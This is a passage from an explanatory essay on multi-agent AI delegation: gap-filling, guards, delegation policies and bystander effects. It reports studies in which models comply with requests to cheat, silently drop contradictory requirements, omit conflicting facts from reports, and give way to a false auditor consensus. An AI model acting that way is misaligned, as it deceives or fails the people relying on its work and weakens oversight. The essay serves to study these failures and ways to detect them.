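Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in 2023 and 2024. Their developers have since replaced these models, so we can't tell from the percentages for machines how current models behave. The results from the first two studies should last longer, because they concern people, and the machine in those studies was a few lines of ordinary code.

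Köbis and colleagues also tried to narrow the zone. With no message discouraging cheating, three of the four models complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating at dice, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. The researchers then added one of three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat prohibition on misreporting. They put each message in the system instructions or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped complying whichever message it received. The other three models still complied most of the time unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the request.

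In the tax task the models complied less to begin with, and more of the messages worked. Even so, the most effective measure was again a specific prohibition at the end of the request, which somebody has to write for each task. Köbis and colleagues don't find this encouraging, since one general rule in the system instructions would be much easier to apply. Their study tested a single handover, from one principal to one agent. A specific prohibition would be even harder to apply in a delegation chain, where a worker gets its request from the agent above it, because each agent would have to keep the prohibition when rewriting the request.

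### Noticing a problem without mentioning it

An agent might carry out a bad instruction because it doesn't notice the problem, or because it notices but doesn't mention it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested these two possibilities separately. The researchers started with 100 tasks, such as writing an email or making a plan, added detailed requirements to each, and then added others that contradicted some of the earlier ones. One task required an email to have exactly five sentences and later required at least ten.

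When He and colleagues asked models directly whether an instruction contained a contradiction, the best models did well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on F1, a measure that combines how many of the contradictions a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. Random guessing scores about 49%. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters did poorly, and some did worse than guessing on most kinds of contradiction.

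The models then received contradictory instructions as ordinary tasks. With one or two contradictions, GPT-4o answered without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases, meeting some requirements and dropping others. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it mentioned the problem in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in 9% it chose a solution and told the user. The stronger models became more likely to mention the problem as the number of contradictions grew.

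GPT-4o scored 84.9% when He and colleagues asked it about contradictions, but it almost never raised one unprompted. This suggests that at least some of the failure to speak up has little to do with comprehension, and that a simple precaution could help. Before an orchestrator passes on an instruction, its developer could have it ask a model directly about contradictions, as a separate step, and hold the task back if the model finds one.

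That would catch blatant contradictions, which is what He and colleagues tested. Their annotators rewrote any conflict that was open to dispute, such as a demand for 150 to 200 words followed by a demand to be brief. "Within 30 days" contains no contradiction, so their test would not have included it. The models were also worse at spotting conflicts between different kinds of requirement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both requirements were of one kind, such as two rules about length, and 74.6% when they were of different kinds. A worker whose policy, deadline and task description come from different places is likely to meet more of these harder conflicts.

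### Friction and its price

Tomašev and colleagues call their remedy "dynamic cognitive friction". An agent should be able to recognise when a request is technically safe but too ambiguous in context to carry out. It should then leave its zone of indifference and either challenge whoever delegated the task or ask a human to verify it. Since they think oversight should vary with the task, a simple and reversible job would need little friction and an irreversible one would need more.

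Friction could catch some errors, but it could also lead agents to query sound requests. In a hypothetical chain, five agents handle an instruction one after another, and each has a 20% chance of catching a mismatch with the principal's intent. If their chances are independent, the mismatch gets past all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. If they all miss the same mismatches, that probability is 80%, the same as with one agent. If each agent also wrongly queries 5% of sound requests, again independently, then 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of sound requests get at least one needless query.

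| Agents in the chain | Mismatch gets through (independent) | Mismatch gets through (shared blind spot) | Sound requests interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| 3 | 51% | 80% | 14% |
| 5 | 33% | 80% | 23% |
| 10 | 11% | 80% | 40% |

Needless interruptions look like a bigger problem when mismatches are rare. If 10 requests in 1,000 contain a mismatch, five independent agents will catch about 7 of them and interrupt the manager over about 224 of the 990 sound requests. That is more than 30 needless interruptions for every useful one, and people in that position tend to start approving requests without reading them.

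Five copies of one model are unlikely to react independently to a contradiction. He and colleagues set their models to give the same answer whenever they received the same text. If five agents each flagged a contradiction about 45% of the time, as Claude 4.5 Sonnet did, it would get past all of them about 5% of the time if they reacted independently, but about 55% of the time if they all reacted alike.

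The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that every agent can see the mismatch. In the complaints example, only A could see that "dead complaints" was vague. Friction is therefore most useful where the principal's own words enter the chain. Sending those words along with each task would also help, because later agents could compare their instructions with them.

Better checks can reduce both kinds of error at once. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a guard that examines each action an agent proposes before the agent takes it. The guard checks in three stages whether evidence in the agent's context supports everything about the action.

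- **The tool.** A user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent picks the tool that sends money. The guard should find that this tool doesn't serve the request.
- **The details.** The tool is right, but the agent has filled in an amount or a recipient that appears neither in the request nor in anything it has looked up.
- **The interpretation.** A user asks an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent decides that this means paying overdue tickets. The request could also have meant rejecting them or just reporting them, so the agent should have asked.

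If a check fails, the guard can block the action and ask the user. She and her colleagues compared it with the usual approach, in which a language model judges whether an action looks acceptable, averaging the results over 11 models. On a set of safety tests, the usual approach wrongly passed 44.3% of the runs that contained a misaligned action, while the new guard wrongly passed 2.1%. On a set of office tasks, the usual approach wrongly passed 32.4% of such runs and the guard 18.7%. Among office runs in which the agent completed its task, the guard interrupted 13.0% and the usual approach 31.2%. Some of those interruptions may have been justified, since an agent can succeed by guessing correctly.

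Even at the lower figure, if five agents in a chain each had a guard that independently interrupted 13% of successful work, half of all successful jobs would stop at least once. The guards could also miss the errors that chains produce, because She and colleagues designed theirs to compare an agent's actions with a user's request. For C, that request would be B's message. B asked C to close the 140 complaints, and every case number comes from B's list, so a guard on C would probably allow it. She and colleagues note that their method can use other sources of context, which here should include the manager's original sentence.

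### The case for a wide zone

There are good reasons to want agents that mostly do as they are told. A company can plan much more easily around an agent that treats the same instruction the same way every time than around one that carries it out one day and disputes it the next.

A wide zone of indifference also helps people control agents. When somebody tells an agent to stop, or to keep away from a customer's account, the agent has to comply without debate, and an agent that weighs every instruction on its merits will weigh that one too. The flat prohibition that Köbis and colleagues used against cheating was also an instruction, and it worked because the models obeyed it.

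Tomašev and colleagues think that today's agents severely lack the capacity to make moral decisions, and that people may never choose to let them make any. If an agent refuses a task because it disapproves, the decision passes from a person who can answer for it to a system that cannot.

These arguments are stronger against an agent refusing an instruction than against it asking about one. When an agent asks, the manager still decides, and does so with more information. A developer could also design an agent to obey at once when somebody tells it to stop or do less, and to ask questions only about instructions to do something new or irreversible.

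Some principals may prefer not to be asked, because a question from the agent would stop them from claiming ignorance. If B had asked whether to close 40 complaints that were still waiting for a reply, the manager could not have said that she didn't know about them. In the die experiments, people cheated most when they could leave the details to the machine. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim not to know how a machine will interpret an instruction.

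When work is easy to undo, an agent could carry on and state its assumption, as Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in 9% of the contradictory tasks. B could have noted in its results that it took "no activity" to mean no message from the customer. That would interrupt nobody, but the note would go to A, and the manager wouldn't see it unless A included it in the summary she reads.

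## How workers fill the same gap differently and how to detect it

Notes on what an agent assumed are useful even when one agent does all the work. They are more useful when several workers share a job, because somebody can compare them. One line from each refund worker, giving the date it counted from, would have exposed the retailer's problem before any customer was refused.

### Why instructions always leave gaps

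Gap-filling means choosing a meaning or a detail that the instructions left open. Anyone who carries out an instruction does some of it, because whoever wrote the instruction hadn't seen every case and didn't think to write down what everybody in the office already knew. Besides the starting date, the retailer's policy might leave these points open:

- Does the thirtieth day count?
- Must the customer write in by the deadline, or must the goods arrive back by then?
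- Which delivery counts if an order came in two parcels?
- Does the refund include postage?

The retailer could answer all of these questions in a longer policy, but that policy would have gaps too. If it specified "30 days from delivery", somebody would still have to decide whether leaving a parcel with a neighbour counts as delivery.

She and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, which lies in the words, from underspecification, which arises when the words and the available context together don't settle what to do. By that definition, "within 30 days" was underspecified for the workers but not for the retailer's staff, who knew to count from delivery. She and colleagues also note that some gaps are deliberate. Someone who asks an agent to send an email usually names the recipient and leaves the wording to the agent.

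Some gaps need a single answer, either because pieces of work have to fit together or because similar cases deserve the same treatment. In divergent gap-filling, workers on the same task, each with its own context, fill such a gap in incompatible ways, and this does harm.

Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024), a tutorial for developers, contains an accidental example. The sample program requests a description of "a new eco-friendly water bottle" and lists its key features as plastic-free, insulated and covered by a lifetime warranty. An orchestrator has three workers write the description in different styles. One worker describes a steel bottle with a recycled polypropylene cap, another describes a bottle made from "100% recycled ocean-bound plastic", and the third describes a steel bottle without mentioning what the lid is made of.

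The workers had not disobeyed anyone, because "plastic-free" never reached them or the orchestrator. The program passes the feature list to the function that fills in the prompts, but neither prompt template has a slot for it. This left the material unspecified, and each worker decided it independently. The program checks that every worker returned some text, then prints the results without comparing them.

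Newer agents have similar trouble in a harder setting, where each agent serves a different principal. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs of such systems in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* Whether an agent contacted another depended mostly on whether its instructions named the missing document. Some agents reported that a document was "not provided" when an agent they had never contacted had it. Others altered constraints such as price ceilings when they delegated part of a task. The message protocol did not reconcile the records that different agents filed, though some agents avoided contradictions by confirming the exact terms with each other first.

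### How likely workers are to agree

Suppose a gap has several possible readings, and a worker chooses reading *i* with probability pᵢ. If m workers choose independently with the same probabilities, the chance that all of them choose reading *i* is pᵢᵐ. Adding this up over the readings gives the chance that they all agree:

P(all agree) = Σ pᵢᵐ

If three workers independently fill a gap, each choosing one option 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, they all make the same choice with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. If the task has five such gaps, and the choices at each are independent of the choices at the others, the workers agree on all five with probability 0.73⁵, or 21%.

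| Split between two readings | Workers | Agree on one gap | Agree on all of five gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 3 | 97% | 86% |
| 90/10 | 3 | 73% | 21% |
| 90/10 | 10 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 50/50 | 3 | 25% | 0.1% |

Even a gap that nearly every worker would fill in the same way causes trouble when there are many gaps or many workers. Workers with different instructions may also prefer different options. If two workers choose between two options and each picks the first 90% of the time, they agree 82% of the time. If one picks the first 90% of the time and the other only 10%, they agree 18% of the time.

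Agreement doesn't show that the workers are right, because they may share a mistake. Suppose 90% of workers would count the 30 days from the order date, when the retailer means the delivery date. Three workers would then all be wrong 73% of the time. Their choices would differ, and so reveal the problem, only 27% of the time, so the retailer was lucky that one of its workers disagreed.

In the water bottle example, two of the three workers called the bottle "EcoFlow", made it of 18/8 stainless steel, and said it kept drinks cold for 24 hours and hot for 12. Nobody had given them these details, and neither saw the other's text. They presumably agreed because they ran on the same model. Comparing their texts would have revealed no conflict over the insulation, although both had made up the figures.

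### What the standard failure taxonomy leaves out

It is hard to say how often workers diverge in practice. The best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes. The modes fall into three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares as 42%, 37% and 21%, but for a set of just over 200 runs, probably an earlier version of the data.

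*LumiMAS* (2025) and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) between them name six modes of misalignment between agents:

- restarting a conversation and losing its context
- failing to ask for clarification
- drifting away from the task
- withholding information
- ignoring another agent's input
- acting inconsistently with one's own reasoning

The list doesn't include workers filling the same gap differently. The closest item is failing to ask for clarification, which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* puts at 6.8% in the runs it classified. Each of the six items describes one agent's mistake, but the refund workers each made a defensible choice, and the treatment was unequal because their choices differed. Someone who read the workers' records one at a time could miss the inconsistency.

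*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the MAST researchers' conclusion that better models alone won't remove these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly structured organisation. The refund case supports this conclusion. A better model might detect that the policy is unclear, but somebody would still have to tell it about the retailer's habit.

### A test with two programmers

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) deliberately produced divergence in an experiment with 51 programming tasks. Each task asked for a class, a unit of code that combines data with the functions that work on it. All the functions must store the data in the same way. If one function keeps job adverts in a list and another looks for them in a dictionary, which finds each item by a label, the class will fail even if each function is correct on its own.

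Two workers each wrote half the functions, and a program joined the halves together. One worker had a standing instruction to use lists, and the other to use dictionaries. For comparison, a single agent with no such instruction wrote the whole class. The table shows the average share of tests that the finished code passed as Chacón Sartori removed detail from the description.

| What the description contained | One agent | Two workers |
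|---|---|---|
| Full explanation with worked examples | 89% | 58% |
| Full explanation without examples | 78% | 43% |
| Short explanation that doesn't name the data structures | 66% | 37% |
| Only the functions' names and inputs | 56% | 25% |

More detailed descriptions helped the two workers because they left less for each worker to decide. When the description told them to add an advert to "the job_listings list", both tended to use a list, whatever their standing instructions. Each followed its own preference when the description said only "Publish positions". The two workers still scored about 30 points below the single agent at every level of detail.

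Part of that difference arose because the single agent had seen the code that sets up the data and the two workers had not. In a follow-up with 50 tasks, workers who could see it still trailed a single agent by about 16 points. Those workers still had their opposing instructions, so the result doesn't establish Chacón Sartori's claim that the penalty comes from working independently and not from the planted preferences. The study had no pair of workers without such instructions, like the refund workers, so its figures probably overstate how often ordinary workers clash. Its models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, also date from 2025.

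Chacón Sartori also built a detector that compares the structure of the two workers' code without running the code or calling a model. With the barest descriptions, it flagged 30 tasks, and 29 of them failed, a precision of 97%. But 43 of the 51 tasks failed at that level, so a detector that flagged every task would have been right 84% of the time. With the fullest descriptions, only 10 of its 23 warnings were correct. Across all four levels of description, it caught 63% of the failures. It couldn't catch failures where both workers used dictionaries but labelled the items differently.

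A similar detector would have found nothing wrong with the refund claims, because all three workers would have returned forms with the same fields, and none of those fields recorded the rule they differed over.

Finally, Chacón Sartori asked a third agent to merge code that two workers had written from the barest descriptions.

| What the merging agent received | Without the conflict report | With the conflict report |
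|---|---|---|
| Barest description | 53% | 53% |
| Full description | 89% | 82% |

With the full description, the code was as good as a single agent's with the same description. The detector's report didn't improve it further and may have made it somewhat worse. The merging agent could learn from the report that the workers disagreed, but not which was right. Similarly, an orchestrator that discovers two refund workers counting from the order and one from delivery still has to ask the retailer what it meant.

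### Conflicts that never reach the orchestrator

An orchestrator can compare two facts only if it receives both. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it receives both, using 11 legal tasks in which agents read a company's documents and report warning signs. The researchers planted 73 conflicts by altering some documents to disagree with others about a number, such as a year's revenue. They didn't tell the agents about the conflicts, and they traced both numbers through each stage of the work.

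The study compared three policies. In the first, one agent did everything. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could read documents itself and choose whether to start workers. Under required delegation, each worker read its own portion of the documents, and the orchestrator had to rely on what the workers told it. Three models attempted every task twice under each policy, giving 438 chances per policy to spot a conflict.

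| | One agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents found both numbers | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both numbers reached the lone agent or orchestrator | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Both numbers appeared in the final report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, the agents found the most conflicting pairs but flagged the fewest. Most of the loss occurred when workers reported to the orchestrator. Workers had together read both numbers in 301 cases, but their reports included both in only 106. A worker that has seen only one revenue figure has no reason to think it remarkable, so it may well leave it out of its summary.

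Required delegation flagged more conflicts than a lone agent when one worker had read both numbers, but fewer when the numbers were split between workers. In the first set of cases, delegation flagged 34% of the conflicts and a lone agent flagged 23%. In the second, delegation flagged 10% and a lone agent flagged 19%. Even when both numbers reached the orchestrator from different workers, it flagged only 6 of 35 conflicts.

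The overall difference is small: a single agent flagged 71 conflicts, compared with 58 under required delegation. One of the three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, did slightly better with required delegation than alone. The policy also changed several things at once. It forced the orchestrator to delegate, divided up the documents and barred the orchestrator from reading them.

Optional delegation did best with all three models, but it isn't clear why. With the two GPT models, workers hardly ever reported both numbers, so reporting both can't explain the improvement.

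These conflicts were in the documents, while the refund workers' conflict came from the instructions. But the refund workers were in much the same position as a worker that had seen only one revenue figure. Two of them counted from the order, and this seemed normal to them, so neither had a reason to mention it when reporting that its 300 claims were done.

### Whether to divide the work at all

One way to avoid divergence is to give the whole job to a single agent. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, recommended this in June 2025 in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). The article imagines a request for a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One worker builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves the wrong way, and a third agent has to combine them.

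Yan argues that both workers need the full record of what the other agents have done as well as the original request, because important details may have come up earlier in a long conversation. Even then, two workers running at the same time can't see each other's choices, and the bird and the background may end up in clashing styles because "actions carry implicit decisions". He recommends a single agent working one step at a time, with a second model to condense the history on long jobs.

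Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) came out the next day and seemed to recommend the opposite. On the company's own research test, an orchestrator with several workers outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. For example, the workers found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while a single agent, which searched one step at a time, failed.

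The system also used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for) as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. In another of Anthropic's tests, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so some of the system's advantage may have come from using more tokens. When Zhang and colleagues gave each policy the same budget, required delegation had no overall advantage.

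Anthropic also saw workers fill the same gap differently. Its early orchestrators gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In response, Anthropic had the orchestrator give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

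The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Cognition's business is coding, and Anthropic said that most coding was a poor fit for multiple agents because its parts depend on each other. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) calls the timing of the two articles a coincidence and notes that both companies thought multiple agents would work first on tasks that only involve reading. By then Cognition was using several agents on a task, but only one of them made changes. Both companies were describing their own products, and neither published enough for outsiders to check the results.

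Dividing only the reading among workers is safer than dividing the writing, but Zhang and colleagues' lost conflicts show that it still carries some risk. The refund workers did more than read, since they paid or refused a customer with each decision.

A single agent would probably have treated the 900 claims more consistently. But if it had counted from the order date, it would have wrongly refused every customer whose claim depended on the starting date, with no other worker to disagree. Long jobs are also harder for a single agent. In *PARSER*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model questions to answer from long documents. When it read everything at once, it got 76% right with 7,000 tokens of text but only 34% with 896,000.

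Li and colleagues' alternative gave each section of the document to a separate worker. The orchestrator sent every worker the same question, collected the answers and used them to write the next question. The method averaged 85% across all document lengths. They designed it for finding facts in documents, but asking every worker the same question is also a good way to find out whether the workers have filled a gap differently.

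### Comparing assumptions on the refund claims

The retailer could keep its three workers and have each return its results with an assumption record, a short list of the open points it settled. Suppose the starting date changes the outcome of 60 of the 900 claims.

1. The orchestrator sends each worker the policy and the manager's original request, and asks for an assumption record. For each open point, the worker gives the reading it chose, any other reading it can see, and the claims that would come out differently under that reading.
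2. The orchestrator sorts the entries by open point. Under "start of the 30 days", two workers have the order date and one has the delivery date. If only one worker listed a point, the orchestrator asks the others how they handled it, because a worker that saw only one reading won't have listed it.
3. The orchestrator holds the 60 claims that depend on the answer and lets the other 840 go ahead.
4. It asks the manager whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery, and tells her that 60 claims depend on it.
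5. The manager says delivery. The orchestrator sends her answer to all three workers, including the one that had it right, and they decide the held claims again. The retailer adds the answer to its policy.

The retailer could also give all three workers the same 20 claims and compare their decisions, which could reveal assumptions the workers didn't notice they had made. If the 20 are a random sample, there is about a 75% chance that the decision on at least one depends on the starting date. Choosing claims close to the deadline would raise that chance.

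Researchers use the same method to check human judgement. For their study, She and colleagues had two people independently label 188 records of agents at work. The two disagreed about eight, discussed them, and removed six unsuitable cases.

A worker might also record one rule and apply another. This is easy to check when the rule concerns dates, because an ordinary program can work out each claim under both rules and compare the results with the worker's decisions. Checking would be much harder for a rule such as "refund goods in reasonable condition".

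Some of these steps have evidence behind them, but no study described here tested the whole procedure.

| Step | What researchers and developers have found |
|---|---|
| Workers report their assumptions | He and colleagues found that models rarely do so unprompted. Whether workers list them reliably when asked is untested here. |
| The orchestrator compares them | Chacón Sartori tested a comparison of code structure, which missed more than a third of failures. |
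| The orchestrator holds affected work | She and colleagues tested blocking actions by one agent at a time, without comparing workers. |
| The principal settles the point | A full specification repaired the code in Chacón Sartori's test, but it came from a file and answered every question at once. |
| The answer reaches every worker | Yan says agents don't pass messages between workers by default, and lists sharing one worker's discovery with the rest as an open problem. |

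The first step is the weakest, since a worker can't report an assumption it doesn't recognise as one. The interpretation check built by She and colleagues may help. The check prompts a model to identify what actions the request would allow, without showing it the agent's proposed action, so that the model doesn't just justify the agent's choice. An orchestrator could do the same with the policy before any worker starts, by prompting a model to identify how many ways each rule could be read.

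That would let the retailer settle the obvious points once and then divide the work. It would still miss gaps that appear only when a worker meets an unusual claim, such as an order that arrived in two parcels. The retailer could find some of those gaps in the assumption records and see where its policy needs more detail. Comparing assumptions therefore works better alongside a fuller policy than in place of one.

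If all the workers made the same wrong assumption, the orchestrator would detect no conflict, and the mistake would go unnoticed. The orchestrator should therefore also show the manager any shared assumption that affects many claims or a lot of money.

### Who answers for a choice that nobody recorded

If all three workers had counted from the order date and nobody had kept assumption records, the file of a wrongly refused customer would contain the policy, the two dates and the word "refused". Nobody would have recorded that there was a choice between the dates, although an investigator might be able to infer it from any surviving execution logs. Shekkizhar and colleagues found a similar problem in their runs, where final records could lose the connection between an action and the instruction that authorised it.

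The AI worker that made the choice can't be held accountable for it. A human agent would owe the principal a duty to interpret instructions reasonably, but an AI worker has no duty to anyone.

The retailer should answer to the customer, because the refusal came in its name and under its policy, and it kept her money. That it never chose the order date is no excuse, because it let a system choose without finding out what the choice was. Being accountable gives the retailer a reason to keep records, since without them it would have to answer for decisions it can't explain.

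The split of blame between the retailer and the vendor should depend on who could have made the choice visible. If the vendor built workers that had no way to report an assumption, much of the fault lies with the vendor. If the workers could report assumptions and the retailer turned that feature off to save money, the fault is mostly the retailer's. This is close to Jiang and Naumov's second-order responsibility. The model developer is less responsible because it couldn't have known how this retailer counts its days.

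Once a record exists, responsibility moves towards whoever reads it. If the manager sees that two workers are counting from the order and lets them continue, the choice becomes hers. That is fair if the orchestrator asks her one clear question and tells her how many claims depend on the answer, but much less fair if she receives 40 assumptions on Friday afternoon and has to approve them all that day.

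## Why agents in a group leave errors for others to catch

The retailer might respond to its wrong refusals by adding an agent to check the workers' decisions, and perhaps another to check that checker. Each added agent gives the others one more agent to rely on. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people behave when they can rely on others to act, and computer scientists have recently adopted their terms and some of their experiments.

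### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, the psychologists Darley and Latané (1968) tested 72 students to see whether the number of witnesses to an emergency could itself keep people from helping. The question arose from a 1964 *New York Times* report that 38 people had watched a man kill Kitty Genovese in a New York street without helping her or calling the police, an account that later research has questioned.

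Each student sat alone in a small room and joined a discussion of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what the other listeners were doing. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

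| Who the student thought was listening | Reported it before the victim's microphone went off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 31% | 166 seconds |

Each group had only 13 to 26 students. Those who stayed in their rooms often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, and many had trembling hands, so they weren't indifferent. Students who knew others were listening said afterwards that it had made no difference to them.

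The victim needs only one person to act. If each of n listeners reports with probability P, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With the percentages in the table, that comes to 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. Having five listeners instead of one therefore made a report no more likely by the end of the seizure, and it delayed the report. After 45 seconds, a single listener would have reported the seizure about half the time, and a group of five not at all.

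### Responsibility, influence and embarrassment

*Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) lists three explanations psychologists have offered for the bystander effect. Under diffusion of responsibility, witnesses split the obligation to help, so each has a smaller share. Under social influence, each hesitates to act unless others are acting. Under audience inhibition, people fear embarrassing themselves in front of a crowd.

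The intercom kept students from seeing or hearing how the others reacted, which ruled out social influence. Embarrassment may still have played a part, since Darley and Latané thought students worried about overreacting and looking foolish.

Ng and Clifton's model shows that embarrassment alone could make people help less as a crowd grows. Suppose each person present has a 12% chance of disapproving if a witness steps in, and the witness minds disapproval twice as much as they enjoy approval. With three witnesses, there is a 32% chance that somebody disapproves, and stepping in is just worth the risk. With four, the chance rises to 40%, and stepping in is no longer worth it. Nobody in this model thinks that helping is someone else's job, so a drop in helping doesn't prove that responsibility has diffused.

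The effect also depends on the situation. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim in 90.9% of them. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, of whom just under four stepped in. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of help by 1.1.

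People in a street can see both the trouble and one another, but the refund workers can't see one another, so they are more like the students on the intercom. An AI agent can't be embarrassed, but it can be told in text that responsibility is shared, or what other agents concluded. The first corresponds to diffusion and the second to influence, and an experiment can vary them separately.

### The volunteer's dilemma

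Self-interest can diffuse responsibility even when nobody is confused or timid, as in the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985. Each of n parties decides whether to act without seeing what the others choose. If at least one acts, everyone gains b. Each party that acts loses c, which is less than b. A party on its own would therefore always act, but in a group each would prefer that someone else act.

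Suppose every party acts with the same probability p. A party that acts gets b − c. A party that waits gets b unless the other n − 1 parties all wait too, so on average it gets b(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹). If one of these were larger, everyone would switch to it, so p can settle only where they are equal. That gives

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

The chance that all n parties wait is (1 − p)ⁿ, and so

P(nobody acts) = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

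If acting costs a quarter of what it gains each party, the results are as follows.

| Parties | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches c/b, which is 25% here. The individual figures for one, two and five parties are fairly close to the students' 85%, 62% and 31%. In the street conflicts, however, more bystanders made help more likely. Two of the model's assumptions fail there, because one helper may not be enough to separate two people fighting, and the bystanders could see whether anybody had stepped in.

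For the formula to describe AI agents, at least four things would have to be true:

- Checking has a cost that affects what the agent does. A model pays for nothing, but training or instructions that favour short, quick answers might have the same effect.
- The agent has information that others are checking, and roughly how many.
- One agent catching the error is enough to stop it.
- The agents choose independently. Copies of one model may instead all check or all wait.

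The formula fits the companies behind the agents better. Suppose checking the refund policy for ambiguities takes $250 of staff time, and a wrong reading would cost the retailer and the vendor $1,000 each. If neither can see whether the other has checked, there is a 6% chance that neither does. If three more companies each have $1,000 at stake, the chance that nobody checks rises to 18%.

### Models that give way to a declared consensus

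Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, claim to have found the bystander effect in language models. They asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a long computer log. Every prompt began with a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess. Shehata and Li added background text from one of three benchmarks: GAIA (research questions), SWE-bench (reports of software faults) or Multi-Challenge (conversations).

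The researchers told each model that zero, one, two, three or five named but fictitious auditors would review its answer. When there were two or more, they added that the auditors had already agreed unanimously on the wrong code. Testing three models on 300 texts with 25 combinations of auditors took 22,500 runs. The table shows how often two of the models gave the right code.

| Model and background | No auditors | One | Two | Three | Five |
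|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, research questions | 100% | 96% | 43% | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, software faults | 100% | 97% | 23% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, conversations | 98% | 25% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, research questions | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations | 87% | 83% | 59% | 75% | 76% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong code in only one of its 7,500 runs. It was almost always right with two of the backgrounds and right about half the time with the conversations, regardless of how many auditors the prompt mentioned.

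Shehata and Li summarise the effect in what they call the Sovereignty Decay Law:

S = S₀ · e^(−(H/γ)·L)

S is the probability that the model sticks to its own answer, estimated from the model's accuracy, and S₀ is that probability with no auditors. H is the difficulty of the task, and γ is the model's resistance to pressure. L, the social load, is the sum of the pressure from each auditor. An auditor's pressure depends on its place in the list, its authority and whether it belongs to the same model family.

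Shehata and Li haven't fitted the law's parameters to their data, and the data don't obviously follow it. If every auditor added the same pressure, GPT-5.4's fall to 23% with two auditors on the software texts would imply about 3% with five, but it scored 37%. Under the law, later auditors can add less pressure but can't remove any. The mix of auditors changed along with their number, as Shehata and Li point out, so the recovery doesn't refute the law, but it doesn't support it either.

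Most of this looks like conformity rather than diffusion of responsibility, despite the paper's title. A single auditor who expressed no opinion changed accuracy by at most four points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background. The large drops came when the auditors had supposedly agreed on a wrong answer. Accuracy then mostly improved as the group grew, whereas diffusion would make it worse. Shehata and Li themselves conclude that the expected consensus lowers accuracy, rather than the mere presence of auditors.

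The exception is GPT-5.4 with the conversations, where one silent auditor cut accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong code in only 7% of those runs, so it may have stopped doing the task, as we would expect if responsibility had diffused. This is weak evidence because it is only one result out of nine. A better test would be to tell the model about five auditors without reporting any opinion from them, but Shehata and Li never mentioned more than one auditor without also announcing a consensus.

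### When a model recognises the experiment

Language models' training data includes descriptions of classic psychology experiments and how people are expected to behave in them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested how much this matters, using Solomon Asch's conformity experiment among others. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of participants gave that answer too.

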